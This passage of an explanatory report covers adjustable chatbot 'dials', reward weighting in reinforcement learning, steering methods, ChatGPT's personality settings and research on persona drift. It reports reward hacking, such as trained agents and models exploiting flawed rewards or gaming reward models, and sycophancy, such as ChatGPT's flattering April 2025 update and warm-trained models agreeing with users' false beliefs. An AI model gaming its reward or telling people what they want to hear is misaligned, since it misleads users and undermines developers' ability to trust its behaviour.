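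Changing standards also make it hard to know whether tuning a system to people's judgements has worked. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) examines this problem in software that generates research ideas. Suppose people rate the software's ideas 5 out of 10 on average, then rate a new batch 6 after developers tune it. If the same people would now give the old ideas 6 as well, the tuning did not improve the ideas. To find out, the developers would need people to rate old and new ideas together. A user who wants to know whether a dial has improved a chatbot could likewise compare old and new answers side by side instead of relying on memory.

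## Why do reward weights go wrong even in expert hands?

Re-ranking scores each item once. In reinforcement learning, reward adds up over every step, and training pushes the system towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total. A quality that adds a little reward at each step can therefore outweigh one that adds a lot once. The system may also learn ways of earning reward that nobody anticipated when choosing the weights.

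Suppose a company trains a chatbot on whole conversations. Settling the user's question earns 3 points and ends the conversation, and each warm message earns w, the weight the user controls. A chatbot that settles the question in two messages earns 3 + 2w, while one that chats for ten messages without settling anything earns 10w. The first scores higher at a weight of 0.3 (3.6 against 3.0), but the second scores higher at 0.4 (4.0 against 3.8). Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore produces a chatbot that never answers the question, whereas the same change selected a warmer, slightly less accurate answer when the dial only chose between two finished answers.

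### Thirty specialists and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write a reward for a very simple task. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. In the task, an agent (a piece of software that acts) moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it must then return to the water to drink.

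Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. During the one-hour session they could train an agent, look at the results, change the numbers and try again. The designers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus.

Participants could have used a correct reward function from the start, one that gives 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Any of the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants used reward shaping, which means adding reward for things that seem to lead towards the goal, such as not being thirsty.

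The researchers worked out the best possible behaviour under each person's final reward weights and checked whether it kept the agent as well fed as the correct answer did. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. The program picked new corners each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who got easy layouts had little warning that their reward could fail on harder ones.

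Booth and colleagues traced most of the failures to how people chose their numbers. Most participants (83%) described ranking states by how good they were, with the highest number for the best state and the lowest for the worst. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant, P25, gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. Because P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under those numbers, the best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

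### How a plausible reward keeps the agent hungry

Participant P23's numbers also look sensible: −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 a step. A trip to the food has to average more than that to be worth making. Suppose the food is d steps away. In a simplified trip, the agent walks there at 0.5 a step, eats for ten steps at 1.0 (the average time before it becomes thirsty) and walks back at −0.05 a step:

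average = (0.5d + 10 − 0.05d) / (2d + 10) = (0.45d + 10) / (2d + 10)

In the smaller of the researchers' two grids, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. At 9 steps, the trip earns almost exactly as much as staying. But if the agent becomes thirsty on the way out, it has to turn back without eating. The last row of the table accounts for those wasted trips.

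| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average reward for a trip that reaches the food | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Chance of becoming thirsty on the way out | 27% | 61% |
| Average reward for all trips | 0.67 | 0.41 |

So the agent fetches food when it is close, and stays at the water and goes hungry when it is far away.

The problem is the reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. In this simplified version, values below about 0.36 work at both distances, and values between 0.36 and 0.72 work only at the shorter one. Nobody could find these limits by thinking about how bad hunger is, because the limits depend on the distance to the food and the chance of thirst.

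P23 noticed the danger, remarking that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water", but still submitted a reward with the flaw. Besides knowing that rewards add up, someone has to calculate the total for every situation the system will meet.

### Numbers that suit only one learner

Trial and error also tends to fit the weights to one particular learning system. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and finished with one that worked in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of those algorithms and submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

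The 68% overstates how badly people did at the task they were given, because their bonus depended on how well a reward worked with their own algorithm, while the researchers tested the reward with different ones. But the result shows that a reward that works well with one algorithm can work poorly with another.

The researchers found the same thing without any participants. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training on them, then lowered the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward, from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07. If a company retrains or replaces the model behind a dial, a user's saved setting could likewise produce different behaviour.

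Trial and error is nonetheless the usual method. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% had used it for their most recent reward function.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Serious flaws also appear in published work, not just in a one-hour exercise, according to a review by Knox and colleagues of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 of the papers used reward shaping, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising them for changing lanes. Staying in lane usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

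For nine of the papers, the researchers could compare the score for crashing halfway through a drive with the score for leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when progress earns reward all along the route. If a full trip earns 100 points and a crash subtracts 20, crashing halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30, while staying parked earns 0.

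Raising the penalty until a crash scores below 0 does not solve the problem. With a penalty of 150, a crash halfway scores −100 and a successful trip scores 100, so a car that crashes on 49% of its trips still scores better on average than a parked one. If people would rather leave the car parked than accept more than one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty has to be about a million points, or 10,000 times the reward for a successful trip. Few people would think of that ratio when asked how much safety matters compared with progress.

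Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver crashes. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. The others were for research systems, whose designers may have kept penalties low because a car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

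Eight of the research groups explained how they set their weights, and all eight used trial and error. As one alternative, Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so the designer can add outcomes up without choosing weights. American transport officials, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A passenger adjusting a slider between "safer" and "faster" has no such figure to use.

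### Wrong weights and wrong measures

A reward can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained software on each flawed reward and scored its behaviour with the true reward.

| Flaw | Example | Led to poor results |
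|---|---|---|
| Right qualities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong or missing measure | Average speed in place of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Right measure, too small an area | Speed recorded only where traffic merges | 1 of 1 |

In the speed example, a car had to join a busy motorway. Small neural networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never got anywhere. In four of the nine cases, the change to bad behaviour came suddenly as the networks grew. A reward that works with today's model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

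The table is somewhat reassuring about dials, because a user can change only the weights, and three of the four wrong weightings did little harm. But four cases are few, and the researchers chose how wrong to make the weights. One of those three weightings, in the video game, also lowered the true score when training ran longer.

A user cannot repair a flawed measure and can make its effects worse by turning up its weight. OpenAI's reward for the "Nerdy" personality had such a flaw. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins in them. Training increased these mentions because they earned reward, even though nobody had decided that goblins were part of being nerdy.

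### Weights in language-model training

In language models, a large change to a reward weight can also have almost no effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). They tested whether a lower weight on length would make the model focus on correctness.

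In one study, researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, then 0.5. On hard competition problems, the share of overlong responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25. Brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so in a smaller model that they tracked step by step, the length score rose almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell for a time. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found a similar difference using software that adjusts the weights during training. The software soon cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the rest to accuracy.

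Liu and colleagues got more predictable results by changing the rule so that a short response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Lowering the weight on length then steadily increased the share of long responses. With their own training method, accuracy on the competition problems was 57.7% under the new rule and 53.1% under the old one. A slider only sets how much each reward counts, so it can't make this change to how the two rewards combine.

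Mistakes in the mix of rewards have also reached the public. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

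An added reward can weaken existing ones because only the proportions between weights matter. If two rewards have weights of 3 and 1, adding a third with a weight of 2 cuts the first one's share from 75% to 50%. OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released it. Users' immediate reactions are therefore a poor check on a setting that makes a chatbot more agreeable.

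### Handing the job to software

Researchers increasingly leave reward design to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop. A language model proposes several reward functions, software trains a policy on each and evaluates the results, and the language model revises the most promising one. The training is needed because it is hard to tell in advance which proposals are good. In one example, a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot to press a button, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

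Rewards from this process typically far outperform handwritten ones. But improvement slows after the first few rounds, probably because later rounds mostly adjust weights without changing the formula's structure. The researchers also tested 30 refinements to the process, many from earlier papers, and only four clearly helped.

High scores did not guarantee good behaviour either. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the task, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had co-written the paper, but the force was measured and does not depend on their judgement.

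Describing the goal in more detail may not help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for managing a pandemic, giving insulin and driving on a motorway. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote rewards that matched it no better than those it wrote with no description. The researchers did better by learning the weights from simulated preferences between imagined outcomes.

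### What carries over to ordinary users

Most users of a consumer dial face an easier task than the specialists did. The company has already chosen the attributes, trained the model and set a default that works reasonably well. It can also limit the dial's range. In the grid task, a designer could have prevented P23's mistake by capping the reward for being hungry but not thirsty at 0.35, with the other three numbers unchanged.

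But a limit is only as reliable as the testing used to set it. A designer who had tried only the easy layout would have thought 0.7 was safe. Settings can also interact, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. The 19 feed sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built have nine positions each, which gives more than a billion billion combinations.

The specialists' most common error, judging how good something is in itself, is harmless for many current dials. It is the right way to set a re-ranking weight, because the system scores each post once. It becomes an error when a dial controls the reward for a system that acts over many steps, such as an agent that manages someone's calendar. Ordinary users are unlikely to avoid the error there. Booth and colleagues cite work by Knox and Stone, who found that non-experts giving feedback to a learning system also judged it moment by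 moment.

Lay users would probably also struggle to predict behaviour from the numbers alone. In a study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people had to pick the reward functions that would lead to better policies. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than chance. A score showing how well each function matched human preferences helped a lot.

The specialists in the grid task had an exact measure of success and could train several agents before submitting one. A chatbot user has no such measure and sees one answer at a time. But the user can turn a dial back within seconds if an answer is bad, whereas a developer who dislikes the result of a reward has to train the model again.

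Being able to turn the dial back is most useful when mistakes show up early and do little harm. Someone might set a travel-booking program to favour cheap fares, try it on a few weekend trips and like the results. They may not discover how the same setting affects a long journey with three connections until the program has booked one.

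## How is a dial built into a language model, and how closely does the model follow it?

A company can't retrain a chatbot every time somebody moves a slider, so it has to do the training in advance. The most direct way is to train a separate copy of the model for each setting. An experiment in *Which Preferences to Train On?* took 11 training runs and about 102 hours on a powerful processor to cover 11 positions of one dial between harmlessness and helpfulness. Adding a third quality, with the same 10% steps, would raise the number of settings to 66. Most methods developed since 2023 therefore try to cover every setting with one model or a few.

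### Scoring an answer on several qualities

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so a dial has no separate qualities to adjust. A multi-attribute reward model scores each named quality separately, and the user's weights combine these scores in the weighted sum described earlier. The scores usually come from human ratings. For the HelpSteer dataset, people rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (2023) combined these ratings with another dataset and trained a model to predict nine attributes.

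ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, adds a second network that reads the prompt and picks the weights:

score(x, y) = g₁(x) × r₁(x, y) + g₂(x) × r₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, each r is the score for one attribute and each g is the weight the network gives that score. Unlike a fixed weight, this could let warmth count for more in a reply about grief than in one about train times. But the network then sets the balance instead of the user.

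### Putting the setting into the model

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets users request a level of each attribute. Developers build it in three main steps:

1. They train a model to predict attribute ratings from answers that people have rated.
2. They use that model to label a large collection of prompts and answers.
3. They train the chatbot to reproduce each answer when it receives the prompt and the labels.

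The third step maximises log π(y | x, a), where a is the list of labels. A user can then put something like "humour:4, verbosity:1" in the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses this format as a point of comparison for its own model, which was prepared for steering from its earliest training.

A level sets how much humour the answer should have, while a weight sets how much of the other qualities the system may give up to get more humour. Users who set levels can therefore request combinations that no answer can satisfy, such as maximum detail and minimum length. Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method, also trains on target levels, but it starts from the user's weights and converts them into levels. This conversion requires the developers to know the range of each score.

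SteerLM learns by imitation, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original method makes the new answers match the requested levels. Its revised version has the model write several answers and trains it towards this target:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

An answer becomes likely if it suits the prompt and the scorer would probably give it the requested ratings.

Other methods put the reward weights in the prompt. In Directional Preference Alignment (2024), the setting is a pair of numbers, v₁ and v₂, whose squares add up to 1. The model writes many answers, and the developers train it on those with the highest v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity. More recent methods use reinforcement learning to maximise the average weighted score across many settings.

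How well a model follows the dial depends partly on which settings it practises on. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, practising mostly on balanced settings worked well for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, it left the model with almost no range, and practising on lopsided settings restored the range. The paper's solution, MAESTRO, keeps shifting practice towards the settings on which the model currently performs worst. It took about 9 hours of computing, compared with 102 for the separate copies, and matched or beat their results.

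Rewarded Soups (2023) avoids training on mixtures altogether. Developers train one copy of the model for each attribute, all from the same starting point, and average their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a network does:

θ(w) = w₁ × θ₁ + w₂ × θ₂ + …

If a parameter is 0.2 in the warm copy and 0.6 in the accurate copy, a setting of 75% warmth makes it 0.3. The method assumes that averaging the parameters also averages the behaviour. It often does when the copies are similar, but training includes no test of this.

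The last method needs no reward at all. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. To find one, researchers record the activity while the model shows the trait and while it does not, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the result back while the model writes:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

new activity = old activity + α × v

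The dial controls α, the strength of the push. Turning it does not set how much the trait should count relative to other qualities, so α is not a reward weight.

### How far and how accurately models move

Training greatly widens a dial's range. MAESTRO tested a model on prompts that named a different pair of attributes from the pair it was trained on. The model covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts. So a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" has little effect on a model without such training.

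*MATO* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When researchers shifted the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2, the trained methods produced evenly spread results. Prompting methods produced uneven results, but their answers scored higher overall. A company that cares most about the quality of an average answer may prefer prompting, even though the dial works less well.

Chang and colleagues tested how accurately models follow requests that include an amount. They asked models to make texts "slightly" or "much" more formal, longer, harder to read or more varied in vocabulary. Each of the 2,048 requests named three of these four attributes. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models typically missed the target by 67% of the requested change, and the larger one by 46%.

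Side effects hardly shrank as models got larger. The best Llama model had a median side-effect score of 0.72, on a scale from 0 (no unrequested change) to 1 (only unrequested change). At 0.72, a text moves about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Models also tended to treat difficult and formal writing as the same thing, and they made larger errors when a request separated the two, as in "harder to read but less formal".

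The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may interpret "slightly" more accurately. But in the study, newer and larger models got closer to the requested amount without reducing side effects much, so better accuracy should not be taken as a sign of fewer side effects.

Training on the task improved accuracy. In a simpler version with two attributes, Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to cut a small model's average error from 0.30 to 0.12. Picking the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model cut it only to 0.21. The side-effect score barely changed with training, going from 0.15 to 0.16. However, the untrained model's score was misleadingly low because the model had copied out the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects.

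Steering vectors are less predictable. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared them with plain instructions for 50 behaviours in a small Llama model. A second language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
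| Misbehaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as instructions for general tendencies but much worse when the model needed specific knowledge. It also damaged the answers, which scored an average of 44 for staying on topic across all trials, compared with about 80 with instructions.

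Turning up the strength made most traits stronger at first and then weaker. Someone who wants a more agreeable chatbot and keeps pushing the slider could end up with one that is less agreeable and makes less sense. A designer could cap the slider at the peak, but different behaviours peak at different strengths.

The effect also varies from one question to the next. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes earlier findings that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Braun tested 36 sets of questions and found steering more reliable when examples with and without the trait formed clearly separate groups along the vector. Bas and Novak found no link between steering success and the distance between the two groups' averages. Both results can be right, because groups whose members vary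 widely can overlap even when their averages are far apart. Braun's explanation for the unreliability is that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), findings like these have dampened early optimism about the method.

### Why a smooth dial can produce a jump

A trained model's behaviour may change unevenly as its weights change, even when the model follows them perfectly, just as the choice between two draft answers did earlier. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) compares the weight to a dial that moves a point along the Pareto front at varying speed.

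At the extreme, the point jumps. Suppose a chatbot can behave in three ways, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for accuracy and warmth. If accuracy has a weight of w and warmth has a weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

- accurate behaviour: w
- warm behaviour: 1 − w
- balanced behaviour: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced behaviour never scores highest. The chatbot switches from entirely warm to entirely accurate as w rises past 0.5.

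This happens because the Pareto front bends inward, which makes it non-convex. The balanced behaviour lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum can select only points on or above that line.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, which softens the jump. Training also usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. In the formula in *One Model for All*, training maximises the average of

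r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

where π_old is the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(total score / β). The table shows the result for the three behaviours if they were equally likely to begin with and β is 0.05.

| Weight on accuracy | Accurate | Balanced | Warm |
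|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.45 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.55 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 94% | 5% | 2% |

Jiang and colleagues show that a penalty of this kind can make the front convex, so that every point on it matches some weight. Their proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy. In the example, the jump becomes a steep slope, with nearly all the change between weights of 0.40 and 0.60. To correct for this, they measure how far the outcome moves as the weight changes, then space the dial's positions evenly along that distance. A dial turned a quarter of the way from warm to accurate would then apply a weight of about 0.47 to accuracy instead of 0.25.

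With even spacing, at the midpoint the user gets the accurate behaviour 42% of the time and the warm one 42% of the time. This mix scores slightly better on average than the balanced behaviour, but most answers will disappoint a user who wanted some of both in each one.

To select the balanced behaviour reliably, designers need a different rule for combining scores. One established option, Tchebycheff scalarisation, measures how far each behaviour falls short of the best score on each attribute, multiplies each shortfall by that attribute's weight, and picks the behaviour whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, that largest shortfall is 0.5 for each of the two extremes and 0.275 for the balanced behaviour, so the balanced behaviour wins, as it does for any weight between about 0.35 and 0.65. With a SteerLM-style dial, a user could also request the balanced behaviour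 directly by setting a level for each attribute.

An example from MAESTRO shows both kinds of change in a real model. The model was asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, so the switch to refusal came somewhere between the last two settings.

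### What a label is worth when a model does the scoring

A dial's label describes what the designers meant to measure, but training follows what the scorer really measures. Suppose people rating warmth tended to favour long answers, which have more room for kind remarks, and the scorer learned this rule:

"warmth" score = 0.3 × real warmth + 0.7 × length

A short, kind reply with 0.9 for real warmth and 0.2 for length scores 0.41, while a long, neutral one with 0.3 for warmth and 0.9 for length scores 0.72. Turning up this dial would therefore produce longer and cooler answers. A user might reasonably conclude that the model was ignoring the setting, even though it was following the score exactly.

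ArmoRM's designers tried to prevent this by subtracting some of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, until none of them correlated with verbosity. Steering can also lengthen answers when no reward model is involved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of steering a model towards compassion. At high strengths, one of them lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while the other two did not lengthen them.

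A scorer can also reward something nobody would think to check for, as OpenAI's reward for nerdiness did when it favoured goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that a feedback loop in training spread them to other personalities.

A useful check is to score the same answers with a different model, and the MAESTRO researchers did this with reward models that had played no part in training. Their method stayed ahead, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context, which had done well with the original reward models, collapsed. It had apparently learned to produce answers that the original models scored highly, which is not quite the same as being harmless or helpful.

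Some attributes are also harder to score than others because people disagree about them. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) compared a language model's scores with the average scores of five human raters. The correlation was 0.97 for empathic language but only 0.54 for how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and the raters also agreed with each other much less on this. Most users could therefore understand an "empathy" dial in roughly the same way, but they might not agree on what a "humanlike" dial means.

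Designers can avoid learned scorers for some attributes. Chang and colleagues measured reading difficulty with a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. Anyone can check how the formula works, but it would give a high score to long-winded nonsense. A learned scorer can take meaning into account, though nobody can read the rule it applies.

### ChatGPT's Characteristics

The best-known consumer version of these dials is Characteristics, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 19 December 2025. It has separate menus for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with the options More, Default and Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) linked the launch to complaints that GPT-5 was less friendly than the model it replaced.

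According to OpenAI's help page, more warmth should make ChatGPT sound kinder and more sincere, and less warmth should make its tone more neutral while keeping answers as long and complete as before. The settings apply to the current chat and to new ones, alongside the user's chosen personality, written instructions and saved memories. The page does not explain which takes priority if they conflict.

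The page illustrates the warmth menu with two sets of tips for a job interview. Both are 26 words long, as promised, but only the cooler set recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. These are only illustrations, but they show how hard it is to change tone without also changing content.

OpenAI does not say on the page how the menus work. The descriptions read like instructions to a model ("Sound more sincere and kind, with a friendly tone"), so ChatGPT may add them to its hidden prompt. OpenAI could also have trained the model to respond to the settings, as it did with the Nerdy personality. The page gives no scale for "More" and no figures on how often ChatGPT follows the settings.

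The four menus have stayed the same, but the default they start from has moved. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list several changes:

- On 22 January, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It called this a "Personality System Prompt Update", which suggests that at least the default tone depends on hidden text.
- On 17 March, it withdrew the Nerdy style and moved the people who had chosen it to the default personality.
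- On 5 May, it replaced the default model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which uses fewer unnecessary emojis.
- On 7 October, it introduced a version of GPT-6 that can choose between text, visuals and interactive elements for each answer.

"More" and "Less" are relative to the default, so a user who chose "More" warmth in December 2025 may have had a noticeably different chatbot a year later without changing the setting.

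There is little public evidence on how well the menus work. Graham Barlow tried them for a weekend for TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* and found that they worked as described and took effect immediately. But Barlow knew which settings were on and changed several at once, including the separate base style. The sample reply with a professional style and less warmth did not sound very cold, as it still called being organised for Christmas "a small victory worth enjoying". Barlow also wanted sliders instead of three options, and different settings for different chats.

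### Does the setting last through a long conversation?

A setting that works in the first reply may fade as the conversation continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instruction stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it influences each new reply less. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) also reports a decline in style, knowledge and staying in character, which was steeper when the user had a task to complete than when the conversation was about the character.

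Reani and colleagues ran the most detailed test of tone. They wrote one system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) for a sarcastic assistant and another for a cold one, which was to be helpful but impersonal and show no empathy. A language model wrote the user's side of 100 conversations, with 100 messages in each. The researchers sent these messages to three models, with each prompt and with no special prompt, and collected 90,000 replies.

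Because the user's messages never changed, each reply could be compared with the same model's ordinary reply to the same message. The table shows the average difference on a 7-point scale. This score combines empathy and humanlikeness for the cold prompt, and harm, negative emotion and inappropriate language for the sarcastic one.

| Prompt and model | Difference early on | Difference late on | Share remaining |
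|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| Cold, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |
| Cold, GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| Sarcastic, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Sarcastic, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% |
| Sarcastic, GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% |

All three models grew warmer despite the cold prompt. Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in" and worry that users can't reliably opt out of a chatbot's emotional style. The name is rather strong, since at least 72% of the difference remained late in the conversations. The effect of the sarcastic prompt faded much more in two of the models but hardly at all in the third, so such fading isn't inevitable in language models.

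The drift was about twice as large in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. Users are most likely to have a good reason for wanting a neutral tone when discussing the first three subjects.

Models can also drift away from their default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three other models and found that long conversations about therapy and philosophy tended to pull them away from their usual assistant character, while conversations about coding did not. A dial for warmth may therefore need testing on the subjects people discuss with the model, as well as over many messages.

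Training may help a setting keep its effect as the text gets longer. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, MAESTRO's lead over other methods was largest on the dataset with longer prompts, where the sentence stating the weights made up a smaller share of the text. The researchers credit the training for keeping that sentence effective, but they tested single answers, not long conversations. A steering vector should also fade less because the software can add it again at every step, but it has the other problems described above.

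Reani and colleagues tested system prompts on models that are now out of date, so their figures don't show how long ChatGPT's menu settings keep affecting its replies. OpenAI could use their method to find out. It could replay the same conversations with warmth set to More, Default and Less, and publish how much the replies differ at the first message and at the hundredth.

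## What else changes when a user turns a dial?

A dial can work as labeled and still change other things. OpenAI says its ChatGPT menus change only style, telling users they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". Its help page reports no tests of whether a warmer ChatGPT makes more mistakes or agrees with users more readily, but other researchers have tested this on similar models.

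### Warmth and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models, including a version of GPT-4o, to be warmer. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and instructed a language model to make the replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with its original version on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

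The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the topic. The warm models made more errors, and the size of the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
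| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Agreeing like this is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. People who turn up warmth may well be the ones who bring their troubles to a chatbot, so they could get most of the extra errors.

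OpenAI's statement about capabilities could be true without ruling out this problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only those tests would conclude that only the models' style had changed.

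### Was it the warmth or the training?

Any extra training can damage a model, whatever style it teaches. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that this explains much of the Oxford result. They built a similar dataset about ten times as large and trained two versions of each of three models, one on the original replies and one on warm versions of them. The table averages their results over the three models for three of the question sets that both teams used.

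| Questions | Fall in accuracy after training on the original replies | Fall in accuracy after training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Trivia | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Medicine | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

Warmth made almost no difference here. But Ibrahim and colleagues had run their own control, training three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. If the conversations themselves had raised the error rates, the cold models should have got worse too.

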